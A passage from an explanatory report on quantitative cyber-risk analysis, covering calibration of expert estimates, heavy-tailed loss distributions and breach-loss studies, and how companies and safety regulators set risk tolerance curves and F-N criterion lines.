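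The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Experts answer seed questions alongside the real ones, drawn from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. Over 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should have about one true value in the bottom bin, nine in each of the middle two and one in the top.

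The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. To calculate it, the analyst computes 2N Σ s ln(s/p) and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each bin, and p is the share that should have. An expert with two, eight, eight and two true values in the four bins scores 0.62. An expert with five in each bin, so that half the true values fall outside the 90% intervals, scores about 0.00014.

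The model multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Information scores usually differ far less between experts than calibration scores do, so in this example the second expert would have almost no influence. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

Testing the weights on the seed questions used to set them would make the method look better than it is. Cross-validation avoids this by setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing the combined forecast on the rest. In tests by Cooke and his collaborators, performance weights have usually beaten equal weights on calibration and information combined. The gain comes from narrower distributions. Calibration on the held-out questions tends to be somewhat worse than with equal weights, so the tradeoff is a poor one for someone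 who mainly cares about the tail.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") relies on discussion instead of a test. Experts study the evidence and answer privately, discuss one another's answers, then answer privately again. The organiser averages the final answers. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and that the experts don't have to agree. They cite earlier research in which discussion made answers more accurate. In their own study, they still had to discard the answers of two cybersecurity experts who had misunderstood the question.

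The two methods can be combined by using seed questions to weight the final answers. But neither gives experts evidence they don't have. If five experts all rely on the same industry report, their similar answers provide little more information than one answer would.

### From general knowledge to cyber incidents

Learning to give good ranges for trivia questions, such as the age of Harvard, may not help people estimate the cost of a breach. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *Training for calibration* (1980) found that the benefits of training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the subjects had used probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

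In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment* (2013), Goldenson and Stoddard ran a test closer to cyber risk. They gave some of Hubbard's general-knowledge questions to 14 graduate students and staff at Carnegie Mellon University. The median share of their 90% intervals that contained the right answer rose from 40% in the first batch to 80% in the fourth. For 29 people answering questions about real software projects, such as how many lines of code a program had, the share rose from 10% to 70% over three batches.

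Seven people took the general training the day before the software questions, and Goldenson and Stoddard compared them with seven who hadn't. The trained group's intervals contained more of the right answers in all three batches, mostly because they were wider. The difference was statistically significant only in the second batch, and it had narrowed by the third. One participant admitted to going back to "bad habits" at first. The trained group's best guesses were not significantly closer to the right answers.

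Data on similar projects may have helped more. When Goldenson and Stoddard added such data from the second batch onwards, the median error in people's best guesses fell from 88% of the true value in the first batch to 19% in the third, though practice may account for some of that. A company that wants better loss ranges should probably give its estimators records of comparable incidents as well as a quiz.

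Even these software questions had known answers, whereas a risk register is about future events. The closest test would be to score a company's own forecasts. This is practical for events such as an outage with a 30% annual chance, because a company that makes a hundred such forecasts a year across its offices and systems can check after a year whether about 30 came true.

Calibration is harder to score when events share a cause. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to look well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. If one software flaw can hit ten offices all at once, an estimator who correctly gives each office a 10% chance will see either none or all of them hit, and will look miscalibrated either way. They suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated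 may be misplaced.

### Events of one in a thousand

Nobody can check an individual's calibration for very rare events in the same way. Suppose an analyst gives a 0.1% annual probability to each of 20 independent risks. If the analyst is right, the first event will happen after about 50 years on average. If the true probability of each is 1%, ten times as high, there is still a 37% chance that none will happen in the first five years, which would make the analyst's record look perfect.

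The Brier score barely penalises such a mistake. For an event with a true chance of 1%, saying 0.1% raises the expected score from 0.0099 to just under 0.01, an increase of less than 1%. The same mistake raises the expected penalty by about 25% under a logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Even with the logarithmic score, it takes many forecasts to distinguish the mistake from bad luck.

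Pooling forecasts from a thousand companies would provide more outcomes, if the companies' risks were independent. But it would test the group's average accuracy, so one company's analyst could still be badly wrong.

The same limit applies to AI systems that make forecasts. A language model can produce thousands of probabilities overnight, so researchers can measure its calibration on 10% and 30% events faster than a person's, as long as the events happen after its training data ends. To check its forecasts of 0.1% events, they still need thousands of independent outcomes, and a thousand forecasts that all depend on the same software flaw amount to little more than one test.

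Analysts can instead split a rare event into more common steps, as FAIR does. An event with a 0.1% chance might require three steps, each with a 10% chance, and people can build a track record on 10% events. But the errors multiply too. If each step really has a 20% chance, the event's probability is 0.8%, eight times the estimate. The second and third probabilities must also assume the earlier steps have happened. An attacker skilled enough to break into the network is more likely than most to get past the next defence, so a figure based on all attackers will be too low.

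## How far does the choice of distribution decide the tail?

The register gives risk C, the severe incident, a 90% interval of $10m to $500m. Even if that interval is perfectly calibrated, it doesn't specify whether the one incident in twenty above $500m costs $600m or $10bn. The analyst decides that by choosing a distribution, perhaps without realising it.

### Four distributions for one risk

The triangular and PERT distributions both need a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and rule out any loss above the maximum. A triangular distribution rises in a straight line to the most likely value, then falls in another to the maximum. Its mean is the plain average of the three figures. A PERT distribution follows a smooth curve that gives more weight to the most likely value, and its mean is (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum) / 6.

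A PERT distribution gives very little weight to values near its ends. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) uses a PERT distribution from 10% to 60% with a most likely value of 40%, and 90% of the simulated values fall between about 22% and 53%. If an expert meant 10% and 60% as the ends of a 90% interval, the simulated interval would be much narrower than the expert intended.

The lognormal and the Pareto have no maximum. With a lognormal, each tenfold rise in the loss cuts the exceedance probability by a larger factor than the one before. With a Pareto, or power law, the factor is always the same:

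P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α, the tail exponent, determines how quickly large losses become rare. A lower α means a heavier tail. Over a 90% interval from L to U, the exceedance probability falls from 95% to 5%, a factor of 19, so α is ln 19 / ln(U / L). For risk C, α is ln 19 / ln 50 = 0.753, and m is $9.3 million.

The table compares the four loss distributions, given that a severe incident has happened. The lognormal and the Pareto both match the register's 90% interval. The PERT and the triangular run from $10m to $600m, with a most likely loss of $70m.

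| Cost of a severe incident | PERT | Triangular | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100m | 63% | 80% | 39% | 17% |
| Over $500m | 0.06% | 3.2% | 5% | 5% |
| Over $1bn | 0 | 0 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Over $10bn | 0 | 0 | 0.0016% | 0.52% |
| Mean | $148m | $227m | $143m | infinite |

The lognormal and the Pareto fit the estimator's answers equally well, but they give the same exceedance probability only at $10m and $500m. A loss above $1bn is 2.3 times as likely under the Pareto as under the lognormal, and a loss above $10bn is more than 300 times as likely. With a 2% chance of a severe incident each year, the lognormal implies a loss above $10bn about once in 3.2 million years, and the Pareto about once in 9,500 years.

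The two distributions also differ inside the interval. The median is $71m under the lognormal and $23m under the Pareto, so asking the estimator for a median would help to choose between them. But an answer near $71m would rule out the Pareto only for ordinary severe incidents, and would give no information about losses above $500m.

An analyst might set the PERT's maximum at $600m to leave some room above $500m, but the chance of exceeding $500m would then be 0.06% instead of 5%. No standard PERT with that maximum can match the register's interval, because putting 5% of losses above $500m requires a most likely loss of more than $300m, which would leave almost no losses below $10m.

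### When the mean is infinite

With an exponent of 0.753, a loss ten times as large is only 5.7 times as rare. Losses between $1bn and $10bn therefore add 1.8 times as much to the mean as losses between $100m and $1bn, and each further tenfold range adds 1.8 times as much as the one before. The total grows without limit, so the mean is infinite, as it is for any uncapped Pareto with an exponent of 1 or less.

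A simulation will still produce an expected annual loss, but the figure depends mainly on how long the run was. Here, a longer run makes the average larger, when it would normally make the estimate more stable. In 10,000 simulated years, about 200 have a severe incident, and the most expensive one typically costs around $17bn, which adds $1.7m a year to the average. In 100,000 years, the most expensive typically costs around $370bn and adds $3.7m a year.

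The loss exceedance curve still works, because the chance of exceeding any particular amount is well defined. An analyst can read off the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded, but can't use expected annual loss to rank such a risk against others or to price its insurance.

### A simulation of the MGM attack

In September 2023 attackers deceived the IT helpdesk of MGM Resorts, a casino company, to gain access, and MGM shut down its systems in response. The attack cost the company more than $100m. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) used the incident to set the inputs for a FAIR simulation. It gave the primary loss a PERT distribution with a minimum of $80m, a most likely value of $94m and a maximum of $120m. The corresponding figures for the secondary loss were $5m, $15m and $40m.

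After 10,000 trials, the annual loss had a mean of $92.6m and a 95th percentile of $122m, only 32% higher, whereas the 95th percentile of risk C's lognormal is three and a half times its mean. The PERT maximums explain part of this difference, because even with every input at its highest value, the simulated loss could not exceed about $236m.

The treatment of frequency narrows the result further. Hossain and Calboreanu estimate about 0.84 successful attacks a year and multiply the loss by this rate, as though 84% of an attack happened every year. If the simulation had drawn a whole number of attacks from a Poisson distribution with that average, 43% of years would have had no loss. About 21% would have had two or more attacks, each costing at least $85m, so the 95th percentile would have been above $170m with the same PERT inputs.

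The inputs also describe what one known attack cost rather than what the next one might cost. Hossain and Calboreanu acknowledge that catastrophic events may have heavy tails and leave Pareto losses to future work. They needed only the mean, because their purpose was to decide when to isolate a network automatically. Treating their $122m as a casino's loss in a bad year would badly underestimate the risk.

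### What the loss data show

*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) was the earliest of these studies to find a power law. It analysed 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations, mostly American, lost personal data. The number of records stolen per incident followed a Pareto distribution above about 70,000 records, with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The exponent stayed roughly constant as the number of incidents grew, and it didn't differ detectably between businesses, universities, governments and medical institutions. Because the exponent was below 1, Maillart and Sornette expected the total number of stolen records to grow faster than the number of incidents.

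Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, reached a different answer using 2,253 publicly reported US breaches. They tested more than 20 families of distribution, including power laws, and rejected all but the lognormal. The two results can be partly reconciled, because Edwards and colleagues fitted breaches of every size, while Maillart and Sornette fitted only the large ones. Edwards and colleagues say that the earlier power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal, and their own largest breaches depart from the fitted line. Thousands of breaches were therefore not enough to determine which distribution describes the tail.

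Records also have to be converted into money. Edwards and colleagues tried two formulas, a flat $201 per record and one in which cost rises with the number of records to the power 0.76, so doubling the size of a breach raises its cost by about 69%. Over three years, total US costs came to up to $179bn with the flat rate and up to $19.9bn with the other formula.

The second formula also makes the tail lighter. If the exponent for record counts is 0.7, the exponent for costs is 0.7 / 0.76, or about 0.92, and the expected loss is still infinite. Raising the record-count exponent to 0.8, the top of Maillart and Sornette's margin of error, raises the cost exponent to 1.05 and makes the expected loss finite.

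Some studies start from monetary losses instead. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) took cyber incidents from a database of operational losses and separated the "cyber risks of daily life" from the extreme ones, because the two need different distributions. An earlier stage of that work, *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015), found 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 operational losses recorded between 1971 and 2009. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024), which used another commercial database, treats an infinite mean as typical of cyber losses, citing Eling and Wirfs among others. It had to modify a standard score for comparing forecasts because the score requires a finite mean. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) also fitted a heavy tail to cyber losses but found a finite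 mean, which it calls a necessary condition for insuring them.

The losses may also be changing too quickly for old data to be a good guide. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) draws on a database of more than 150,000 incidents and finds that the median loss rose from $190,000 to almost $3m in about 15 years. "Tail loss" events rose only fivefold, to $32m, so an extreme loss fell from about 34 times the typical one to about 11 times. But *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) combined three large datasets and found that losses had been getting smaller over time, both in money and in records. The studies cover different periods and use different methods, but an analyst who relied on only one of them would not know that the direction of the trend is in dispute.

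All these sources depend on which incidents become public, and small losses are the easiest to miss. The largest losses are better documented, but there are few of them. The 100 largest cyber incidents of five years had total reported losses of $18bn, according to Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020). A $10bn loss to one company would be more than half of that total, so the Pareto estimate for risk C extends far beyond the losses that are common in the record.

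### Counting victims instead of dollars

Insurers worry most about one event that hits many of their customers at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events with at least two victims. These included the attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software and the faulty CrowdStrike update.

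They measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. Dollar figures from the claims would have been misleading, because an insurer pays nothing below the deductible or above the policy limit, and many claims were still open. The four events in the data already known as major catastrophes all ranked in the top ten by victims. Victim counts matched cost only loosely, though. CrowdStrike had the highest estimated cost of the four, $1.7bn, but came third by victims.

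The fitted tail exponent was 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times as rare. (The paper reports 1.74, the exponent of the probability density, which is always higher by one.) The power law passed the plausibility test. A lognormal and a power law with a cutoff fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Henderson and colleagues chose the pure power law because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

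They then refitted the power law to 10,000 random resamples of the events. The estimated return period for an event 100 times the size of MOVEit averaged 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. They value MOVEit at $2bn for this purpose, so the larger event would be a $200bn loss. They conclude that the insurance market could bear it.

The average of 206 years is too reassuring because a few resamples with light tails give return periods of thousands of years and pull it up. Averaging the annual probabilities instead would give a chance higher than 1 in 206 whenever the refits disagree. The dollar figure also assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Historical data cast doubt on the predicted frequency as well. The model predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1bn, nine such events happened between 1998 and 2026.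 Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the historical losses came before 2005.

The exponent of 0.74 describes losses to a whole economy, so it does not confirm risk C's 0.753, which came from one estimator's interval for one company. The study is more useful to an insurer, or to a company that wants to know how often a shared cause might affect all its suppliers.

### Fitting the tail separately

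An analyst does not have to use one distribution for everything. The peaks-over-threshold method, which Eling and Wirfs and Malavasi and colleagues both use, keeps only losses above a high threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amount y by which they exceed it:

P(loss − u > y, given loss > u) = (1 + ξy / β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β has the same units as the loss, and the shape ξ determines the tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is like a Pareto with exponent 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is negative, the largest possible loss is u − β/ξ. The analyst can therefore use the data to estimate which kind of tail fits instead of assuming one in advance. A theorem of extreme value theory justifies this form by showing that, for a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approach it.

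Choosing the threshold is the hard part. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit, and if it is too high, few losses remain. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, tried thresholds that left between 102 and 20 data breaches. They settled on one that left 50, because the estimated maximum was roughly stable at higher thresholds.

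Few companies have suffered 50 extreme losses, so most would have to estimate the tail from industry data. Dividing those data by type of incident may not improve the estimate. Malavasi and colleagues found that common classifications of cyber incidents were useful for predicting the frequency of losses but often no better than random groups for predicting their size.

For risk C, an analyst could keep the lognormal up to $500m and attach a Pareto tail above it. The median would stay at $71m, and 5% of incidents would still cost more than $500m. The tail exponent would determine the rest:

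| Tail above $500m | Over $1bn | Over $10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, exponent 0.75 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1.3% | 0.013% |
| Lognormal | 1.3% | 0.0016% |

At $1bn, the highest figure is a little over twice the lowest, so a company that would fail after losing $1bn can get a usable answer without settling which distribution best describes the tail.

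### Caps with a reason

Capping the cost of an incident makes any mean finite. If risk C follows the Pareto, the mean cost of an incident is $92m with a cap of $1bn, $184m with a cap of $10bn and $346m with a cap of $100bn. C's contribution to the expected annual loss is then $1.8m, $3.7m or $6.9m, compared with $2.9m under the lognormal. Because the cap changes the result so much, it needs a better basis than an expert's feeling about the worst case.

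Some limits on losses are physical. A company that holds five million customer records can't lose fifty million. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest losses rose with the number of employees to the power 1.3, so organisations ten times as large had worst losses about 20 times as large. A small firm that copied its tail from the whole industry would include losses it could never suffer. Other limits are financial. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so its value is a sensible cap on a curve of their losses. That cap would be wrong on a curve that includes harm to customers and creditors, who would bear the rest.

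A cap estimated from past losses is less reliable. Wheatley and colleagues studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records and found that the tail had become heavier, with its exponent falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They also found strong statistical evidence of a maximum breach size, which they estimated at about 200 million records and expected to grow by half within five years. In 2017 Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 theft had affected all three billion of its accounts, ten times the maximum they had projected for 2020.

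### Uncertain parameters

The exponent is an estimate, and using only its best value makes the tail too light. Suppose an analyst thinks that risk C's tail exponent above $500m is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Using the average, 1.5, gives a 0.06% chance that a severe incident costs more than $10bn. Averaging the probabilities for 1 and 2 gives 0.13%, more than twice as much, and nearly all of it comes from the heavier tail, where the exponent is 1.

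A simulation can include this uncertainty by drawing an exponent at the start of each simulated year and using it to draw the loss. Some models estimate uncertainty but then drop it. In *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), Shaffer and Voicu estimate a probability distribution for how well each security control works, but use only one conservative value in the calculation. They say this discards the variance but is adequate for ranking. Ranking is much easier than estimating the chance of a $10bn loss.

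The width of the expert's interval can matter more than the distribution family. If the register's interval has only a 50% chance of containing the loss, the corrected lognormal described earlier gives a 4.4% chance that a severe incident costs more than $10bn, eight times the Pareto figure based on the original interval. An analyst who switches to a Pareto therefore still needs to check whether the estimator's ranges are too narrow.

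A single blended curve hides these disagreements, so an analyst can also draw several curves. Kaplan and Garrick proposed such a family for different frequencies, and it can be extended to different distributions. For risk C, the lognormal and Pareto tails would start together at $500m and move steadily apart as losses increase. A board deciding how much insurance to buy for losses up to $1bn would see annual chances of 0.026% and 0.059% of a loss above that limit. If it would buy the same policy at either figure, it doesn't need to choose between the distributions.

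## How is a risk tolerance curve drawn, and what follows when the loss curve crosses it?

In the simulation of the three-risk register, the company has about a 0.8% chance of losing more than $100m next year. Whether that is too high depends on how much risk its leaders will accept. A risk tolerance curve, drawn on the same axes as the loss exceedance curve, shows the highest probability they will accept of exceeding each loss.

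### Asking the executives

Hubbard and Seiersen get the curve by interviewing an executive. The analyst names a loss and a probability, say a 10% chance of losing more than $10m in a year, and asks whether the company would accept it. The analyst raises the probability if the executive says yes, or lowers it if the executive says no, until the answer changes. This gives one point on the curve. The analyst then repeats the process for a much larger loss and joins the points.

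A risk tolerance needs a probability as well as an amount, such as a 2% chance of losing $100m. An executive may start by refusing any chance of that loss, but no precaution can bring the chance to zero, as the insurance broker WTW points out in *A conversation about risk should start with a question about tolerance* (2021). WTW suggests translating the loss into figures that executives already watch. If losing $100m would cut earnings per share by 5%, they can consider how shareholders and the board would react.

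Insurers tend to fix a probability and then set the loss they will tolerate at that probability. Karen Clark, who founded the catastrophe-modelling firm AIR, says that most of their formal tolerances are based on the 100-year and 250-year losses, which have exceedance probabilities of 1% and 0.4%. Most insurers also have "informal" tolerances.

A question about risk tolerance has to specify a period. Brown, in *How Cyber Resilience Tolerates Losses Within Limits*, asks whether a company is comfortable with a 34% chance of losing at least $20m over three years, which is about 13% a year if the years are independent and equally risky. An annual tolerance also needs an annual loss curve, because using a curve for a single incident can cause worse confusion. In an article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, Tony Martin-Vegue draws a loss tolerance line on a chart where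 the ransomware curve assumes that an attack has happened. On such a curve, risk C has a 39% chance of exceeding $100m, compared with 0.77% a year in the register.

Brown, who works for a cyber insurer, wants finance and security to decide the company's risk tolerance together, because finance arranges the insurance and holds the cash reserves while security works to make losses less likely. If the company has already bought cyber insurance, the policy limit gives part of the answer, since it shows how large a loss the finance director wants to avoid paying from the reserves.

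*Elicitation and Elucidation of Risk Preferences* (2005), by a working party of the Casualty Actuarial Society, calls the process of reaching agreement "neither simple nor brief", partly because executives often mean different things by risk. If one executive will accept a 1% chance of losing $100m and another only 0.1%, averaging their answers makes less sense than averaging two forecasts, because a tolerance has no true value to estimate. Someone with the authority to put the company's money at risk has to settle the disagreement.

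### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

A lecture on HSTalks defines risk capacity as the loss an enterprise can bear without risking its continued existence. For banks, 2013 draft principles from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) define it as the most risk a bank can take before it breaches its capital and liquidity requirements or its obligations to depositors and others. Risk appetite is the amount of risk a bank is willing to take, within that capacity, to carry out its plans.

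Definitions of tolerance vary more. *Risk Appetite*, a guide from the British risk managers' association Airmic, defines it as the most an organisation will take of each particular risk. The FAIR Institute's *What Exactly Is a Risk Decision?* distinguishes appetite from tolerance by whether the organisation has a choice. Appetite extends to the worst loss curves that leaders would choose in pursuit of their goals, and tolerance to the worst they would put up with if they had no choice. A company might turn down a new product with a 0.3% chance of losing $100m, yet live with the same chance from a flaw in software it already runs.

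Capacity is an amount on the graph's horizontal axis, and the height of the tolerance curve at that amount is the chance of ruin the executives accept. Few executives would think of it that way, so the analyst should explain it to them.

### The register against its tolerances

Suppose the executives of the invented company give four answers:

| Loss in a year | Highest accepted probability | Probability from the register | Tolerance |
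|---|---|---|---|
| Over $1m | 30% | about 25% | met |
| Over $10m | 5% | 4.2% | met |
| Over $100m | 0.5% | 0.78% | broken |
| Over $1bn | 0.01% | 0.026% | broken |

Risk C, the severe incident, causes both breaches, since it accounts for almost all losses above $100m.

If the analyst joins the four answers with straight lines on logarithmic axes, the loss curve crosses the tolerance curve at about $27m. But nobody asked the executives about $27m, and they might have meant that 5% was acceptable for anything up to $100m, in which case the breach starts at $100m. Before anyone acts on a crossing between two answers, the analyst should ask the executives about that amount.

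A crossing shows that the estimated probability of exceeding some loss is higher than the executives said they would accept. They can then reduce the risk, pass it to an insurer, stop the activity that causes it, or decide to accept more than they first said. How much a remedy is worth depends on how far it lowers the loss curve and what it costs, neither of which the crossing shows.

The analyst's choice of distribution can remove either breach without any change to the company, so a breach doesn't prove that the true probability is too high. If C follows the Pareto distribution from the previous section, with the same 90% interval, the chance of losing more than $100m falls to about 0.34% and that breach disappears, but the one at $1bn gets worse. The PERT raises the chance of losing more than $100m to about 1.3%, but it removes the breach at $1bn because it caps the loss from C at $600m.

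A simulation can also miss a breach by chance. The risks in the register produce an average of 2.6 losses above $1bn per 10,000 simulated years, and the tolerance allows one. About 27% of runs of that length will contain one such loss or none, and in those runs the company will appear to have met its tolerance.

A band around the loss curve shows some of this. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Risk Analysis Results* describes software for dams and levees that can draw a 90% band along with the mean and median curves, and that plots a tolerable risk limit on the same graph. Where the limit runs through the band, the analysts don't know whether the dam meets it.

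### Two curves that break tolerance in different places

Suppose the company is choosing between two plans, and each breaks one tolerance:

| Loss in a year | Tolerance | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $10m | 5% | 8% | 3% |
| Over $100m | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Over $1bn | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.03% |

The tolerance curve doesn't rank P and Q. P looks better when measured by how far each exceeds the limit it breaks, which is a factor of 1.6 for P and three for Q. Q looks better on expected annual loss, which is about $0.8m for Q and $1.1m for P if every loss is only just above one of the three amounts. A company that could survive losing $1bn might sensibly prefer Q, and one that couldn't might prefer P.

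Mathematicians have reduced the comparison to a single number. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) replaces the fixed probability in value at risk with one that varies with the loss, which amounts to a tolerance curve. The new measure is the largest loss at which the loss curve is above the tolerance curve. It is between $10m and $100m for P and at least $1bn for Q, so Q ranks as riskier. A later paper, *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (2016), notes that the measure can distinguish distributions with the same ordinary value at risk but different tails. But the measure doesn't account for how far the loss curve is above the tolerance curve, or for any breach at a smaller loss.

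The FAIR Institute would show leaders two curves at a time and ask which they prefer, since leaders are paid to make such choices. Repeating this would rank any number of curves, provided the leaders' preferences aren't circular, as when they prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

### Moving the line

Executives who see the loss curve before setting a tolerance may choose one that the curve already meets. In *From Measurement to Management*, Freund (2024) has executives choose with the curve's results in front of them. His table for a company with revenue of $4.49bn lists possible thresholds as shares of revenue, alongside the probability of exceeding each one, taken from the company's own loss curve. The executives pick a threshold of about $5m, but the average loss is $8.56m. Freund concludes that if the company won't pay for better security, it chose the wrong threshold and should choose another.

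He has a point, because a limit that a company won't spend anything to meet isn't really its limit. Brown also thinks tolerance depends on price. He asks what a company would pay each year to cut the chance of losing $20m from 34% to 10%, and the chance of losing $100m from 20% to 5%. But the line can't restrain anyone if the company moves it whenever meeting it would cost money. The executives in the example could clear both breaches just by raising the tolerated probabilities from 0.5% to 1% and from 0.01% to 0.03%.

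It would be better to hold the interview before anyone sees the simulation and to keep the first answers on file. Executives could still change them, but they would have to record who made each change and why. Boultwood (2025) describes starting from past results as common for risk indicators. That approach has a similar weakness, because a company tends to accept whatever it is used to.

### Dividing the curve among units

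A company with many departments may want to give each its own tolerance, which the FSB calls a risk limit. Copying the company's curve to every department could let the company as a whole exceed its tolerance. If the curve allows a 0.5% chance of losing more than $100m, and ten independent departments each run that risk, the chance that at least one of them loses more than $100m is about 4.9%.

Dividing each probability by ten keeps that chance at 0.5% or less, even if the departments share causes of loss. The company could still lose more than $100m if one software flaw cost every department $11m, and no department's own curve would show that total.

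Equal shares also raise false alarms. If the register's three risks belong to three departments, each gets a third of the 30% tolerance for losses above $1m. The department responsible for outages has a 15% chance of such a loss, which exceeds its 10% limit even though the company is within its tolerance. At $100m, the outage and data-theft departments use almost none of their shares, while risk C uses more than four times its share. Uneven shares would fit better, but to set them the company has to simulate all the departments together, which already produces the combined curve.

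### Limits on deaths

Safety regulators drew such lines decades before cyber security practitioners did. They use F-N curves, which are exceedance curves that plot the frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. The limit is called a criterion line, and it is defined by an anchor point and a slope on logarithmic axes.

In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if accidents killing 50 or more people are likely more than once in 5,000 years. Analysts usually draw a line through this point with a slope of −1, so that an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. The Dutch guideline for hazardous sites allows accidents that kill ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years. Its line has a slope of −2, so an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare.

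| Deaths in one accident | British line, slope −1 | Dutch line, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 billion years |

The steeper slope reflects an aversion to large accidents. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, calculates that a slope of −2 gives each death in a 100-death accident 100 times the weight of the death in a single-death accident. He thinks such weights quickly become absurd, and would rather estimate and count the indirect consequences of large accidents. The invented company's tolerance curve has a slope of −1 between $10m and $100m and about −1.7 between $100m and $1bn, so its executives are especially averse to the largest losses.

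The British line is the upper of two lines that divide risks into three bands, in a scheme set out by the consultancy Risktec. Only extraordinary circumstances can justify a risk above the upper line, and a risk below the lower line needs no further reduction. Between the lines, the operator must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Dutch line, by contrast, is a guideline that local authorities may exceed if they give their reasons.

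Britain is less strict in practice than the scheme suggests. When the regulator estimated the risk around some 1,400 major-hazard sites, about 50 exceeded the limit for 50 deaths. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions where the only concern is the number of people one accident might harm, although operators should look to take low- or reasonable-cost measures voluntarily in the short term.

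### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. A system with F-N curve F(n) is tolerable under a criterion line C(n) when F(n) ≤ C(n) for every n. Its "intolerability" is the largest value of F(n)/C(n), which is 1 for a system that only just passes.

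This measure depends only on the worst point on the curve. Høj compares two systems that the rule rates equally because both just meet a line of slope −1. One can have only one type of accident and causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The other, whose curve follows the line the whole way, causes 0.075, or 7.5 times as many.

The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) works through an example with the line C(n) = 1/n. One system has an accident that kills 10 people once every ten years on average, and the other has one that kills 100 once every hundred years. Each has an intolerability of exactly 1. Evans and Verlander say that the limit for both together must be the sum of the two limits, 2/n, and that if each system only just passes, the pair should too. The combined frequency of accidents killing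 at least 10 is 0.11 a year against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. For accidents killing at least 100, it is 0.01 against 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. The combined intolerability is the larger ratio, 0.55, so the pair passes easily.

If both kinds of accident become 50% more frequent, each system has an intolerability of 1.5 and fails, but together they score 0.825 and pass. A regulator could therefore reject two plants on separate applications and approve them on a joint one.

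Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012) notes that process-safety engineers also set limits of this kind for financial losses. The arithmetic is the same. Suppose one subsidiary has a 15% chance of losing $10m against a limit of 10%, and another has a 1.5% chance of losing $100m against a limit of 1%. Both exceed their limits, but their parent can still be within its own. Its chance of losing $10m is about 16% against a limit of 20%, and its chance of losing $100m is about 1.5% against a limit of 2%.

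This inconsistency is a smaller problem for a company than for a regulator. A regulator can treat a plant, an industrial estate or a whole industry as the system, and its verdict may depend on which it picks. For a company whose losses all come out of the same reserves, the obvious choice is to judge total losses. Applying the tolerance curve to that total and treating departmental limits as rough guides mostly removes the inconsistency.

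The objection about the worst point applies fully to companies. A 5% chance of losing just over $10m only just meets the example company's tolerance and has an expected annual loss of $0.5m. A loss curve that follows the tolerance curve from $10m to $100m and then stops also only just meets it, but has an expected annual loss of about $1.65m.

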